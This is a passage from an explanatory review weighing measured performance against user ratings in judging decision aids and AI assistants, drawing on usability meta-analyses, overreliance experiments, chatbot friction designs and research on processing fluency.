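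In these cases the better display was also simpler, so dislike of effort can't explain why users preferred the other one. They seem to have assumed that a display with more in it would be more informative. Unlike the benefits of spaced study, the harm from a cluttered map is immediate, but users can easily miss a delay of a second or so per reading unless they time it.

### Why the view needs a systematic gap

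Even a designer who has measured results needs a theory about ratings. A test may cover too short a period or count the wrong errors, and a user's objection may be the first sign of either problem. How seriously the designer should take the objection depends on how often users object to designs that work.

Suppose users object to 80% of the demanding designs that fail and 20% of those that work. An objection is then four times as likely if the design fails, and the designer should check her measurements again. If users object to 60% of both kinds, she can't learn from an objection whether the design works. Collecting more ratings would not help, because averaging over ten thousand users removes the effects of luck and individual taste but leaves any mistake that most of them share.

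The painting and physics experiments are good evidence that people can share the same mistake about which method works better. In both, most people favored the less effective method, as Bjork's theory would predict. The experiments don't show how common such mistakes are, because researchers have more reason to write up a result when preference and performance surprisingly disagree. Studies that pool satisfaction and performance across many products are better evidence of how common they are. In the medical trial, a careful experiment with nearly the same questionnaire, users preferred the method that worked better.

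To justify overruling users as a general policy, supporters of measured results have to claim that people systematically underrate effective but demanding aids. The evidence is strongest for a narrower case, in which the better method feels confusing or halting, the alternative feels smooth, and users don't see separate results for the two.

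## Second view: users' ratings count because effort is a real cost

A user can misjudge how much an aid helped her and still be right that it was tiring to use. People who hold the second view can therefore accept the painting and physics results. They take an aid's benefit from the measured results, use ratings to estimate the time, effort and displeasure of using it, and judge the aid by the benefit minus those burdens. A designer who looks only at accuracy ignores the burdens, and would have to approve an hour's delay if it prevented one trivial mistake.

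### Effort in the usability standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) counts effort in its definition of usability. *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2023, defines usability as how far particular users in a particular setting can achieve their goals effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction.

*Effectiveness* is how accurately and completely users achieve their goals. *Efficiency* is the resources they use, including time, human effort, money and materials, relative to the results. *Satisfaction* is how far users' physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet their needs and expectations. Effort therefore counts under efficiency even if nobody asks users whether they are satisfied. A judge-first screen that improves decisions but adds half a minute to each one is more effective and may be less efficient.

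The definition includes no rule for weighing the three against each other. A designer can use it to show that an accuracy score is incomplete, but she still has to decide how much extra effort a gain in accuracy is worth.

### The effort-accuracy account

In *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993), John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson argue that people trade accuracy against effort whenever they choose how to decide. Suppose someone is comparing four apartments on rent, size, commute and noise. The thorough method is to score each apartment on each feature, multiply each score by the feature's importance and add up the results. That takes 16 readings, 16 multiplications, 12 additions and 3 comparisons, or 47 steps. Picking the cheapest apartment takes 4 readings and 3 comparisons, or 7 steps.

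Payne, Bettman and Johnson counted steps like these in computer simulations. Shortcuts often came close to the accuracy of the thorough method with much less work, though the best shortcut depended on the decision. Looking only at rent, for example, works well when rent matters far more than anything else. Under tight time limits, a shortcut could be more accurate than the thorough method, because time ran out before the thorough method was finished. In experiments, people also changed their methods to suit the task, so someone who settles for a less accurate method may be making a sensible choice.

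The information-systems researchers Peter Todd and Izak Benbasat applied this account to decision aids. In experiments they published in 1992, people with an aid used no more information than people without one, even though the software took over some of the work. They seemed to use the aid mainly to save effort. Later experiments by the two researchers suggested that people do adopt a more thorough method when the aid makes it about as easy as the shortcut.

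The same reasoning could explain overreliance. Accepting an AI's recommendation takes almost no work, while checking it may take as much as deciding alone. Someone who accepts advice without checking it may be saving effort on purpose, especially if little depends on the answer. Shaw and Nave found that payment and feedback made people reject wrong advice more often, which is consistent with this explanation.

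However, saving effort makes sense only if the person knows roughly how much accuracy she is giving up. The planners who believed that what-if analysis had helped them did not know this. The account explains why people save effort, but it doesn't show that they save the right amount.

### What 30 extra seconds are worth

Suppose a new version of an aid raises accuracy by two percentage points and adds 30 seconds to each case, the same delay as in the 2021 experiment's wait design. Over 100 cases, users make two more correct decisions and spend 50 more minutes, which is 25 extra minutes for each additional correct decision.

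The net value per case is

$$gV - tw - d$$

where $g$ is the gain in accuracy, $V$ is the value of a correct decision over a wrong one, $t$ is the added time, $w$ is the value of that time and $d$ is the displeasure, expressed as the payment a user would want for putting up with it. The table compares a packer choosing a box for a parcel with a doctor making a diagnosis, leaving out displeasure at first. All the amounts are invented.

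| | Choosing a box | Making a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong decision | $3 | $5,000 |
| Value of the user's time | $24 an hour | $180 an hour |
| Benefit per case (2% of the cost of a wrong decision) | $0.06 | $100 |
| Cost of 30 seconds | $0.20 | $1.50 |
| Net value per case | −$0.14 | +$98.50 |

The delay produces a net loss for the packer but a large net gain for the doctor. If each would want 50 cents a case to put up with the new version, the packer's loss grows to 64 cents and the doctor's gain falls to $98. Users' displeasure changes the decision only when the other costs and benefits are fairly close.

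A doctor's pay can understate what her time is worth, even when she is making a diagnosis. Suppose she has 500 minutes, takes five minutes a case and is right 80% of the time. She sees 100 patients and diagnoses 80 correctly. With the delay from the more accurate aid, she sees about 91 and, at 82% accuracy, diagnoses about 75 correctly. If nobody else sees the other nine, the more accurate aid leads to about five fewer correct diagnoses. It might still be preferable if a wrong diagnosis does more harm than a late one, but a designer who compared only accuracy per case would miss this tradeoff.

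### Do people prefer the systems they do better with?

So far, the second view requires only that ratings measure effort. If people also tend to like the systems they perform better with, ratings also give some information about how much a system helps.

*Measuring usability* (Nielsen and Levy, 1994) compared users' preferences with their performance across 57 published studies. In about three-quarters of the cases, users preferred the system they did better with. The correlation was 0.44, according to MeasuringU's *Do Users Fail A Task And Still Rate It As Easy?*, which takes the figure from a 2001 article by Nielsen. That article nevertheless gives "Don't Listen to Users" as the first rule of usability.

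Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk (2000) had 87 people solve 20 information-retrieval tasks about programming problems and found a negligible correlation between how long people took and how good their solutions were. They concluded that researchers should measure effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction separately and not expect them to correlate.

In *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, Hornbæk and Law (2007) tried to settle the matter with raw data. They contacted the researchers behind 386 studies and obtained usable data from 73. In the table, a positive correlation means that better results on one measure went with better results on the other.

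| | Studies | Average correlation (95% interval) | Studies with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness and satisfaction | 39 | 0.164 ± 0.062 | 86% |
| Efficiency and satisfaction | 45 | 0.196 ± 0.064 | 81% |
| Effectiveness and efficiency | 54 | 0.247 ± 0.059 | 87% |

Hornbæk and Law report error rates of about 13% with the interfaces people preferred and 18% with the others. The preferred interfaces were also about 20% faster.

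These correlations are weak. If both scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.164 means that the more satisfied of two users is also the more effective one about 55% of the time, compared with about 65% for a correlation of 0.44. Nielsen and Levy's correlation may be higher partly because they used published summaries, whereas Hornbæk and Law used individual scores, which contain more chance variation.

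With correlations this low, one user liking the design she did worse with needs no special explanation, but a consistent reversal across a whole group, as in the Harvard physics classes, does. Liking and performance went together at least slightly in most of these studies, so something about the better method must have put people off. Effort and confusion are obvious candidates.

Liking may also be a poorer guide for decision aids than for the systems in these studies. Hornbæk and Law separated mistakes people made along the way, such as clicking the wrong button, from mistakes in the finished work. Avoiding mistakes along the way correlated with efficiency at 0.441, while avoiding mistakes in the finished work correlated at only 0.155. Someone who misclicks usually notices and loses time correcting it, whereas someone who accepts a wrong diagnosis may finish sooner and never find out. However,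 they found no sign that the correlations were weaker for complex tasks, although only 14 of the 73 studies used such tasks.

Researchers disagree about whether such weak correlations count against treating usability as a single concept. *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009), a reply to Hornbæk and Law, found evidence of one underlying quality with an objective and a subjective part. The essay *Is the Report of the Death of the Construct of Usability* points out that a concept can also combine independent parts.

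Supporters of the second view can accept either position. If satisfaction always rose and fell with accuracy, designers would not need to measure it separately. A weak correlation means most of the variation in ratings comes from something other than accuracy. Some of that variation is probably noise, but some may come from the effort and displeasure that they think designers should count.

### How much accuracy people give up for enjoyment

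Herbert Simon asked in 1973 whether workplaces should sacrifice some efficiency to make work more enjoyable. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2026) put a version of his question to 800 people in the United States. Each participant played a manager assigning 63 projects either to an AI or to a human worker. For each project, they saw how much more or less accurate the human would be than the AI, and how much more or less the worker would enjoy the project than her usual task, from −100 to 100.

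Collins and colleagues then estimated how much weight people gave to each number. In the first experiment, with 200 participants, 3.46 points of enjoyment made up for one point of accuracy. If the AI was 10 points more accurate, the typical manager would be about as likely to choose the human as the AI when the human would enjoy the project 35 points more than her usual work.

People gave more weight to sparing the worker an unpleasant project than to giving her a pleasant one. One point of accuracy was worth 3.01 points of enjoyment when the project was worse than her usual work and 4.05 when it was better. If people judge decision aids the same way, they would give more weight to an aid's unpleasantness than to an equal amount of pleasantness.

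The other 600 participants also learned whether each project's stakes were low, medium or high. The enjoyment needed to offset one point of accuracy rose from 2.96 points at low stakes to 4.03 at medium and 6.11 at high. Relative to accuracy, participants gave enjoyment about half as much weight at high stakes as at low stakes, but they did not ignore it. This roughly matches the example of the packer and the doctor, except that a cost-benefit calculation could make enjoyment nearly irrelevant at high enough stakes.

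Collins and colleagues do not claim that these are the right rates, and a designer couldn't apply them directly to an aid, because a point of enjoyment on their scale has no fixed relation to a point on a satisfaction questionnaire. The participants were also imagining someone else's enjoyment and had nothing at risk. Showing them only two numbers may have suggested that they should use both. The study is better evidence that many people consider a worker's experience a legitimate reason to accept somewhat worse results.

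### Do users know what they are rating?

Supporters of measured results can reply that ratings are unreliable even as a measure of effort. Bailey (1993) argued for keeping performance and preference separate and testing performance directly. Later evidence gives some reason to distrust users' reports about their own work. In six of the studies that Hornbæk and Law analyzed, users' judgments of how well they had done had an average correlation of 0.22 with their actual results, which was not significantly different from zero.

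Users can also misjudge time. *The Difference of Preference versus Performance Can Differ* compared two online and two paper formats. People were right 76% to 78% of the time with all four, but afterward they rated their accuracy from 6.8 to 8.8, with both online formats scoring higher than the paper ones. One online format and one paper format took almost the same time (107 and 105 seconds), yet people rated the online one much higher for speed (6.9 against 4.3). A general liking for the online formats may have influenced both the accuracy and speed ratings. Accuracy ratings given during the work varied less, from 8.3 to 9.1. A designer who wants to account for time should therefore measure it, and should probably ask about effort during the work rather than at the end.

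Users may also not know why they prefer what they prefer. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) studied when people want AI to draft an email for them. Its 16 scenarios varied in urgency, the effort of writing a reply, the importance of the sender and whether the request was routine. Fifty people who regularly handled email at work each saw 15 pairs of scenarios and chose the one in each pair where they would rather have the AI's help.

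Effort predicted these choices fairly well, with a correlation of 0.597 across the scenarios, and urgency did not predict them at all. But when participants ranked the four factors afterward, they ranked urgency first. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails are easier to remember, and that wanting help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid mental work.

Lai and colleagues overstate this by calling it a complete inversion of preferences. Urgency had an average rank of 2.06 and effort 2.18, so participants considered them almost equally important. With only 16 scenarios, the study could also have missed a moderate effect of urgency.

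The researchers also tested how well different weightings of the four factors predicted the choices. Weights based on the participants' stated ranking predicted 57.7% of the choices correctly, slightly fewer than equal weights (58.9%), while weights based on their behavior predicted 61.3%. The behavioral weights had an advantage because they came from the same participants' choices. The stated weights also gave urgency 40% and effort 30%, a much wider gap than the average ranks suggest.

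Even taken at face value, the results support only part of the reply. They give us reason to distrust users' explanations of what they want. But the participants only imagined getting help, so the study doesn't show whether people misjudge the effort of using an aid they have actually tried. The participants' choices also support the second view's main premise, since they wanted help most with the emails that were hardest to write and gave effort more weight than they later acknowledged.

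## Third view: better design can make an aid both effective and liked

People who hold the third view think designers can change the effort an aid requires, while the first two views take that effort as given and disagree about how much it should count. They attribute the gap between results and ratings to particular designs, such as one that makes every user wait 30 seconds on every case. A designer could instead make the AI's advice easier to check, give users a more useful question to think about, or ask for extra thought only on the cases where it is likely to help.

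### Making the AI's advice easier to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, apply the effort-accuracy account to AI advice. Someone who sees an AI's answer can accept it, work out the problem alone or check the answer. In a simple version of their argument, checking is worthwhile when

$$qV > c$$

where $q$ is the chance that checking turns a wrong answer into a right one, $V$ is the value of a right answer and $c$ is the extra effort of checking. An accurate AI makes $q$ small, so people will check only if checking is easy or a lot depends on the answer.

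An explanation helps only if it makes checking easier. If reading the AI's reasoning takes as much work as solving the problem, a person who was going to accept the answer will still accept it. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is why many earlier explanations failed to reduce overreliance, including those in the 2021 meal experiment. They suggest that forcing designs work by making the advice take more effort to accept. Their account matters to the third view because a clearer explanation could reduce overreliance by saving the user work.

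They tested it in five experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. The mazes ranged from 10 by 10 squares to 50 by 50, and a simulated AI usually suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could spot the mistake. Another group got the route as a written list of moves ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace themselves.

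In the easy and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance. In the hard mazes it reduced overreliance, and total accuracy also rose, although the accuracy analysis was exploratory. The written routes did no better than no explanation. The researchers had predicted that highlighting would also help in the medium mazes, and they suggest that those mazes weren't hard enough. That may be right, but it means a designer can't use their account to predict how hard a task must be before an explanation helps.

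Higher pay also reduced overreliance in a fourth experiment, which paid people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each hard maze they got right. With an AI that is wrong a fifth of the time, perfect checking would add at most 10 cents a maze at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower one, so it was reasonable to accept the AI's answer unchecked at the lower rate.

The researchers also measured how much people valued the explanations, which is more informative than a questionnaire. Participants chose between earning 100 credits (10 cents) for doing a maze with only the AI's answer and earning fewer credits for doing it with an explanation. The computer adjusted the lower payment after each choice to find the point where the two options seemed equally good. In medium mazes, people gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted route than for a written one. They gave up about 17 more credits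 for highlighting in medium mazes than in easy ones.

So people would pay for the kind of explanation that reduced overreliance, as the third view predicts. However, highlighting had improved on the bare answer only in the hard mazes, and the researchers did not measure what people would pay for it in those mazes. People may have been paying to save effort rather than to avoid mistakes.

One version of the highlighting seemed to eliminate overreliance. It turned the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who used it never accepted a wrong answer. But the sample was tiny, and software that can detect an illegal move could reject the route itself and look for another. Designers need explanations that expose mistakes the software can't detect.

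Mazes also suit this approach unusually well, because following a line is much easier than finding the route. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that highlighting in image software usually shows which parts of a picture influenced the AI. A radiologist who sees a highlighted patch on an X-ray knows where to look but still has to work out whether the AI read it correctly.

### Partial and contrastive explanations

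A designer can also use the explanation to make the user think. A *partial explanation* leaves out some of the AI's reasoning so that the user has to fill it in. Ghosh and colleagues list partial explanations among the approaches that have reduced overreliance, citing *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, a 2025 paper by de Jong and colleagues. One maze display used by Vasconcelos and colleagues was also partial, because the highlighted route stopped at the wall. Its 16 users overrelied less than people with no explanation, but not clearly less than those who saw the whole route. Stopping there also made the AI's mistake easier to see, so this result is weak evidence that gaps in an explanation make people think.

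*Contrastive explanations* address a likely misunderstanding. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, argue that most AI explanations are one-sided because they justify the AI's choice without considering what the user was thinking. Their software predicts what a person would probably choose, then explains how the AI's choice differs. Suppose the goal is to cut carbohydrates from a plate of rice, chicken and beans. An ordinary explanation for replacing the rice might be that it is high in carbohydrates. If most people would replace the beans, a contrastive explanation would add why replacing the rice cuts more.

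In an experiment with 628 people, contrastive explanations improved participants' ability to make decisions on their own, compared with one-sided explanations, and did not lower the accuracy of their decisions. Many studies of AI advice don't measure this kind of skill. The result doesn't show that the aid made decisions more accurate, and the paper's abstract gives no results for overreliance or user ratings. The method also depends on predicting the user's choice well. When the prediction is wrong, the user may have to read a correction of a mistake they didn't make.

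### Asking for effort only where it helps

The same research group has also worked on *adaptive support* learned from data. This approach uses records of what help earlier users received and how they did to choose what help to give each person on each case. One user might get an explanation, while another gets no advice until she has made her own judgment. Ghosh and colleagues cite related work by Swaroop, Buçinca and others, who identified a group of "over-reliers" who put in less effort and feel less in control when they use AI. A system could show a more demanding screen only to those people.

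The invented AI that is right in 80 of 100 cases shows how much this could matter. In the less favorable of the two judge-first examples, judging first raised accuracy from 20% to 50% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 95% to 85% when the AI was right. Suppose the software flags 25 cases as doubtful, including 15 of the AI's 20 mistakes.

| | Cases with the extra step | Correct decisions out of 100 |
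|---|---|---|
| AI-first on every case | 0 | 80 |
| Judge-first on every case | 100 | 78 |
| Judge-first on 25 random cases | 25 | 79.5 |
| Judge-first on the 25 flagged cases | 25 | 83.5 |

Requiring the same extra step in every case results in two fewer correct decisions, while requiring it only in the flagged cases results in three and a half more, with a quarter of the effort. The step raises accuracy by 30 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 10 points when it is right, so it increases correct decisions overall wherever the AI's chance of being right is below 75%. In the flagged cases, that chance is 40%.

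This is the best argument for the third view, because it gives users and designers what they want without assuming that anyone learns to enjoy the effort. But it depends on flagging the right cases. Random flags would leave users slightly worse off than AI-first users, and an AI that assigns high confidence to its worst mistakes would flag the wrong cases. Users might also treat unflagged cases as safe and check them less than before. Finally, software trained to improve ratings might learn to remove the extra step, so someone still has to decide what it should be trained to improve.

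### Prompts for checking an AI's plan

AI tools often show users a plan of the steps for a longer writing task before carrying it out. Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review such plans, and the drafts based on them, for five writing tasks, including analyzing product reviews and tidying up council meeting minutes. Three of the plans each contained a planted error, such as a missing step, that was repeated in its draft.

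One group reviewed the AI's work without a prompt. A second group answered the *assumptions* prompt by picking a step in the plan and identifying what the AI had assumed. A third answered the *what-if* prompt by picking the most critical step and considering what would happen if it failed or changed. The last group answered both prompts. Everyone then wrote feedback on the AI's work, and the researchers counted it as overreliance when someone accepted work with an error.

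Overreliance was lowest with the assumptions prompt and highest with the what-if prompt, a significant difference. The assumptions group's feedback was also the most accurate overall, though again the difference was significant only in comparison with the what-if group. The four groups did not differ significantly in cognitive load, a combined score for mental demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people thought they had done.

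These results support the third view's claim about effort. Both prompts made people stop and think, but they had quite different effects on overreliance, and the more effective one was no more tiring. The effort a design requires seems to matter less than whether it directs people to something that reveals mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that people can easily find a plan's assumptions in its steps, while imagining a different outcome requires them to work through the consequences for the rest of the plan.

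The ratings are less encouraging. The abstract states that users found the what-if prompt more helpful than the assumptions prompt, but the difference was not significant. Users rated the two prompts together as significantly more helpful than either one alone, so they weren't objecting to the extra effort. But the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance compared with any other group, so a designer who followed the ratings would have added a second prompt for no clear benefit. If users can't tell which prompt works, making a prompt more effective won't reliably make it more popular.

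The results were slightly different in separate interviews with 12 people who tried both prompts and the version without a prompt. Six preferred the assumptions prompt, four preferred what-if, and one preferred no prompt. Trying the alternatives may help people judge them, but 12 people are too few to show it.

It is also unclear whether the assumptions prompt is better than no prompt, which is what a designer most needs to know. The main results show no significant difference between the two in overreliance or accuracy. In an appendix that adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, accuracy is 33% with the assumptions prompt, 52% with no prompt and 58% with what-if, which reverses the order in the main results. People also do better on the tasks with errors in the adjusted analysis, but worse on them in the main results. Both reversals would make sense if the adjusted analysis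 had accidentally counted wrong answers as right. The paper does not mention the conflict.

### Six ways to slow down a chatbot

*Friction* is any added step, delay or limit that makes a product slower or harder to use. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) compared chatbots with six kinds of friction to an ordinary chatbot and to writing unaided. In each of the eight conditions, 24 participants wrote a paragraph of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power and universal basic income. They rated their workload and how strongly they felt the writing was their own. Later in the same session, they tried to recall what they had written and to pick out their own sentences from similar ones.

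| | What the user had to do | Felt ownership (out of 5) | Clear memory gain over ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | Nothing extra | 2.00 | – |
| Hold Reveal | Hold down four keys to see the reply | 3.00 | Recall |
| User Echo | Write a tentative answer before the reply | 3.04 | None |
| Timer Lockout | Reopen the reply every 15 seconds | 3.21 | Recall |
| Less is More | Work with one sentence per reply | 3.38 | Recall and recognition |
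| Think Multiplier | Write at least 20 words to get about half as many back | 3.92 | Recall |
| Elenchus | Answer questions, with no text supplied | 4.25 | Recall and recognition |
| Writing unaided | Write without AI | 4.71 | Recall |

All six frictions increased workload and time. The ordinary chatbot took 3.15 minutes on average, and Think Multiplier took more than twice as long. Users' sense of ownership also rose with all six, so the same person could feel both more frustrated and more attached to the result. Whether users rated friction well or badly therefore depends on which question they were answering.

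The effect on memory seems to depend on what the effort was for. Elenchus and Less is More left people to put the paragraph together, and they remembered its wording better. User Echo, the closest to a judge-first design, raised frustration the least of the six but did not clearly improve memory, perhaps because the chatbot then supplied a full answer that people could adopt. Other effort was wasted. One participant got past Think Multiplier's minimum length by typing repeated letters, and another described supplying 100 words to get back 50 as "not a good trade-off."

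Participants also wanted different help at different times. Someone who had already settled on an argument wanted supporting facts from Elenchus but got more questions. Many said they would like to switch between questions and direct answers. Chen and Gero conclude that friction may work better as a set of options than as a fixed rule, although users would then have to recognize when they need friction.

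For a paragraph this short, writing without AI was faster on average than using any of the six friction designs, and it produced the highest ownership and the best recall. The aid might still have improved the writing, but the researchers did not score its quality. They also did not measure accuracy or overreliance, so the experiment can't show whether any of the frictions improved people's decisions.

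### How often designs met both goals

| | Overreliance | Total accuracy | Users' ratings or choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted routes in hard mazes | Lower than with no explanation | Higher | People gave up pay for highlighting, but in easier mazes |
| Contrastive explanations | Not in the abstract | No loss compared with one-sided explanations | Not in the abstract |
| Assumptions prompt | Lower than with what-if, not clearly lower than with no prompt | Higher than with what-if, not clearly higher than with no prompt | Less helpful than both prompts together |
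| Six chatbot frictions | Not measured | Not measured | More ownership, but more workload and frustration |

In these results, only the highlighted routes come close to meeting both goals, and the evidence that they helped comes from different mazes than the evidence that people valued them. This only weakly supports the claim that designers seldom have to choose between the two. The narrower claim that some of the effort is avoidable has better support, especially for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Designers of aids for such tasks should try to make checking easier before they add a delay.

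An experiment on adaptive support could test the broader claim. Researchers would randomly assign people to get the extra step on every case, on no cases, on the cases the software flags, or on an equal number of random cases. The last group would show whether any benefit comes from choosing the right cases or just from asking for less effort. Researchers would measure overreliance, total accuracy and ratings for the same people doing the same task. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain in accuracy from 80% to 83.5%, as in the invented example, they would need about 2,000 decisions in each group, and more if some people are consistently better than others. If the third view is right, the flagged group should make more correct decisions than the group with no extra step and rate the aid about as highly.

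## Whether ease is a sign of learning or of a correct answer

People who would judge a decision aid by measured results and people who would count users' ratings disagree about what a good rating is evidence of. Much of the disagreement concerns *processing fluency*, how easy it feels to read, hear or understand something. Ratings that reflect this ease help show how well an aid works if ease usually accompanies learning and correct answers, but they can mislead if it often comes from something else, such as large print or a confident speaker.

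### How people use ease as a cue

Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023) explain in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a review written for physicians, that people have to infer what they know from indirect signs, including ease. A reader notices that a sentence was easy to read but usually not why. It might be familiar, well written or clearly printed. She then credits the ease to whatever she is judging, so the same ease feels like learning when she is judging whether she will remember the sentence and like truth when she is judging whether it is true.

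Rhodes and Castel (2008), in *Memory Predictions Are Influenced by Perceptual Information*, give several examples of ease of reading affecting people's judgments. Reber and Schwarz (1999) found that people were more likely to accept statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" when they appeared in an easy-to-read color. Oppenheimer (2006) found that readers judged a writer more intelligent when the font was easy to read.

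Rhodes and Castel tested whether print size has a similar effect on a *judgment of learning*, a person's estimate of how likely she is to remember something. Twenty students saw 42 words for five seconds each, some in 18-point type and some in 48-point type, and rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were of recalling each one. After about five minutes of listing US states, they tried to recall the words. Across the 36 words the researchers analyzed, average confidence was 49 for words in small type and 61 for words in large type, but the students recalled both about equally well.

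In a second experiment, 28 students went through the procedure twice with different words. Their average confidence fell from 47 on the first list to 32 on the second, probably because the first test had taught them that they would remember less than they expected. But they rated the large words higher on both lists (43 against 36 on average), although they recalled 21% of each size, so taking the test doesn't seem to have corrected their mistake about print size.

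The effect also persisted when the researchers warned students that print size hardly matters. It disappeared when they made the large words hard to read, which suggests that students were responding to ease and not to size itself.

Other researchers think beliefs matter too. Someone may expect to remember words in large print better because she assumes that large print is memorable, whether or not it feels easier to read. Su, Li and colleagues (2018), in *How font size affects judgments of learning*, measured both beliefs and ease of processing, using the time people chose to spend on each word as a sign of ease. They report that people's beliefs about how easy each word was helped explain the effect of font size on their judgments, and that the strength of this effect depended on what they believed about print size and memory.

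The illusion doesn't always appear, either. In one experiment in *Do Judgments of Learning Impair Recall When Uninformative Cues Are Salient?*, people studying word pairs gave average ratings of 38.6 for large print and 37.5 for regular print, not a significant difference. *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?*, a 2016 post on the teaching site Improve with Metacognition, argues that there are no good grounds for thinking such contrived effects harm real studying, and that researchers should examine more realistic differences in ease, such as how smoothly an instructor speaks.

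### Fluent and halting lecturers

In 2013, Carpenter, Wilford, Kornell and Mullaney showed students one of two short videos of an instructor explaining the same scientific concept. In the fluent version, the instructor stood upright, kept eye contact and spoke smoothly without notes. In the other, the instructor slumped, looked away and spoke haltingly from notes. Students who watched the fluent version expected to remember more and rated the instructor as better prepared and more effective, but they did not remember significantly more.

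Because a short video is very different from a course, Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues (2016) used a 22-minute lecture in *The effect of instructor fluency on students' perceptions of instructors*. Later findings conflict. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, report that fluent delivery affects confidence but not learning, while Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020), in *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*, report that it can affect both.

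Fluent lecturing could plausibly improve learning, because students may stop listening to someone who mumbles and loses his place. If it does, students who expect to learn more from a fluent lecturer are partly right, but they overestimate the benefit by an unknown amount. An experiment that finds higher confidence but no significant gain in learning can't rule out a small gain.

### Misinterpreted effort

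People in the lecturer experiments overrated ease as a sign of learning. The physics students who felt they had learned less from active classes may have made the related mistake of taking their own effort as a sign that they weren't learning. Kirk-Johnson, Galla and Fraundorf called this the *misinterpreted-effort hypothesis* in 2019. They had learners try a demanding way of studying and an easier one, rate each for effort and for how much they had learned, and choose one for later use. Learners who found the demanding method more effortful tended to think they had learned less from it and were less likely to choose it.

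Mistaking effort for a sign of poor learning is different from disliking effort. A student who avoids testing herself because it is tiring may reasonably decide, even after being told that it works, that the extra marks aren't worth the trouble. But if she avoids it because the struggle makes her think she is learning nothing, the same information could change her mind. A designer can therefore respond to the mistake with an explanation, but addressing the dislike requires either a less tiring design or a benefit large enough to justify the effort.

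The evidence for the hypothesis comes largely from correlations between learners' own ratings. A student who really is learning little from a method may also find it more effortful, and she would be right to abandon it. To show that effort itself lowers learners' estimates of how much they learn, researchers would have to change how effortful a method feels without changing what it teaches.

### Why ease is often a fair cue

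People would probably not judge learning and correctness by ease so widely if those judgments were usually wrong. Familiar words are easier to read, and people who know a subject well can follow a text on it more easily. True statements may also feel easier because people hear them more often, at least on subjects where accurate sources outnumber inaccurate ones.

Fraundorf and colleagues conclude that people's judgments of their own knowledge are reasonably accurate in many circumstances. For example, when people can skip questions, they tend to skip the ones they would have got wrong. Judgments of learning also become more accurate after a delay. In a meta-analysis that the review cites, their correlation with later performance was 0.42 when made immediately after studying and 0.75 when made later. Nearly everything is easy to recall right after studying, but what is still easy to recall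 after a delay is more likely to be remembered on the test. A designer who wants to know how much users learned might therefore get a better answer by asking them the next day.

How much ease reveals about truth depends on how much more common it is among true statements than among false ones:

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{easy})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{easy})}=\frac{P(\text{easy}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{easy}\mid\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}$$

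Suppose half of the statements a person reads are true, and 80% of the true ones but only 40% of the false ones read easily. An easy statement is then true two times in three, so relying on ease is better than guessing. If someone rewrites all the statements so that 90% of both kinds read easily, an easy statement is true only half the time. A reader who keeps trusting easy statements as before will be overconfident, even though her habit used to work. (These numbers are invented.)

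Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond "Made with AI"* that AI has made polished prose a less reliable sign of competence. It was always an imperfect sign, but producing it used to take education and editing. AI can now produce it with little effort, whether or not the content is true.

### The hard-to-read font dispute

If ease makes people overconfident, they might think more carefully when a text is harder to read. In 2011 Diemand-Yauman, Oppenheimer and Vaughan reported that people remembered more from material in hard-to-read fonts, in a laboratory and in high school classes. The idea was attractive because changing a font costs nothing.

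Later evidence did not support the claim that hard-to-read text improves learning. In 2015 Meyer, Frederick and colleagues examined a similar claim, that hard-to-read fonts help people solve puzzles with tempting wrong answers. They combined the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found that the fonts slowed people down slightly but had no effect on how many puzzles they solved. In 2018 Xie, Zhou and Liu published a meta-analysis of experiments on learning from text and found that making the text harder to read had practically no average effect on recall or transfer, the ability to apply what one has learned to new questions.

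Some experiments still find a benefit from hard-to-read text. Lai and Zhang (2021), in *The Influence of Signaling on the Disfluency Effect in Multimedia Learning*, gave 64 students a five-page lesson on how lightning forms. Half of them got text that was hard to read, and half of each group also had the important content highlighted in color. Reading difficulty did not significantly affect how much of the lesson students could write down afterward. The table gives the average number of acceptable answers, out of 8, on four questions that required students to apply the lesson.

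| | Clear text | Hard-to-read text |
|---|---|---|
| Without highlighting | 1.50 | 2.66 |
| With highlighting | 2.72 | 2.69 |

Lai and Zhang conclude that hard-to-read text helped with or without highlighting, but their averages show a benefit only without highlighting. Highlighting the clear text worked just as well, so a designer would have little reason to choose the blurry version.

The results also don't fit the usual explanation, that difficult text makes readers less confident and so they work harder. Students with the hard-to-read text were no less confident that they could answer later questions. They didn't report more mental effort overall, and among students with highlighting, those with the hard-to-read text reported less. With only 16 students in each group, chance may explain part of the benefit.

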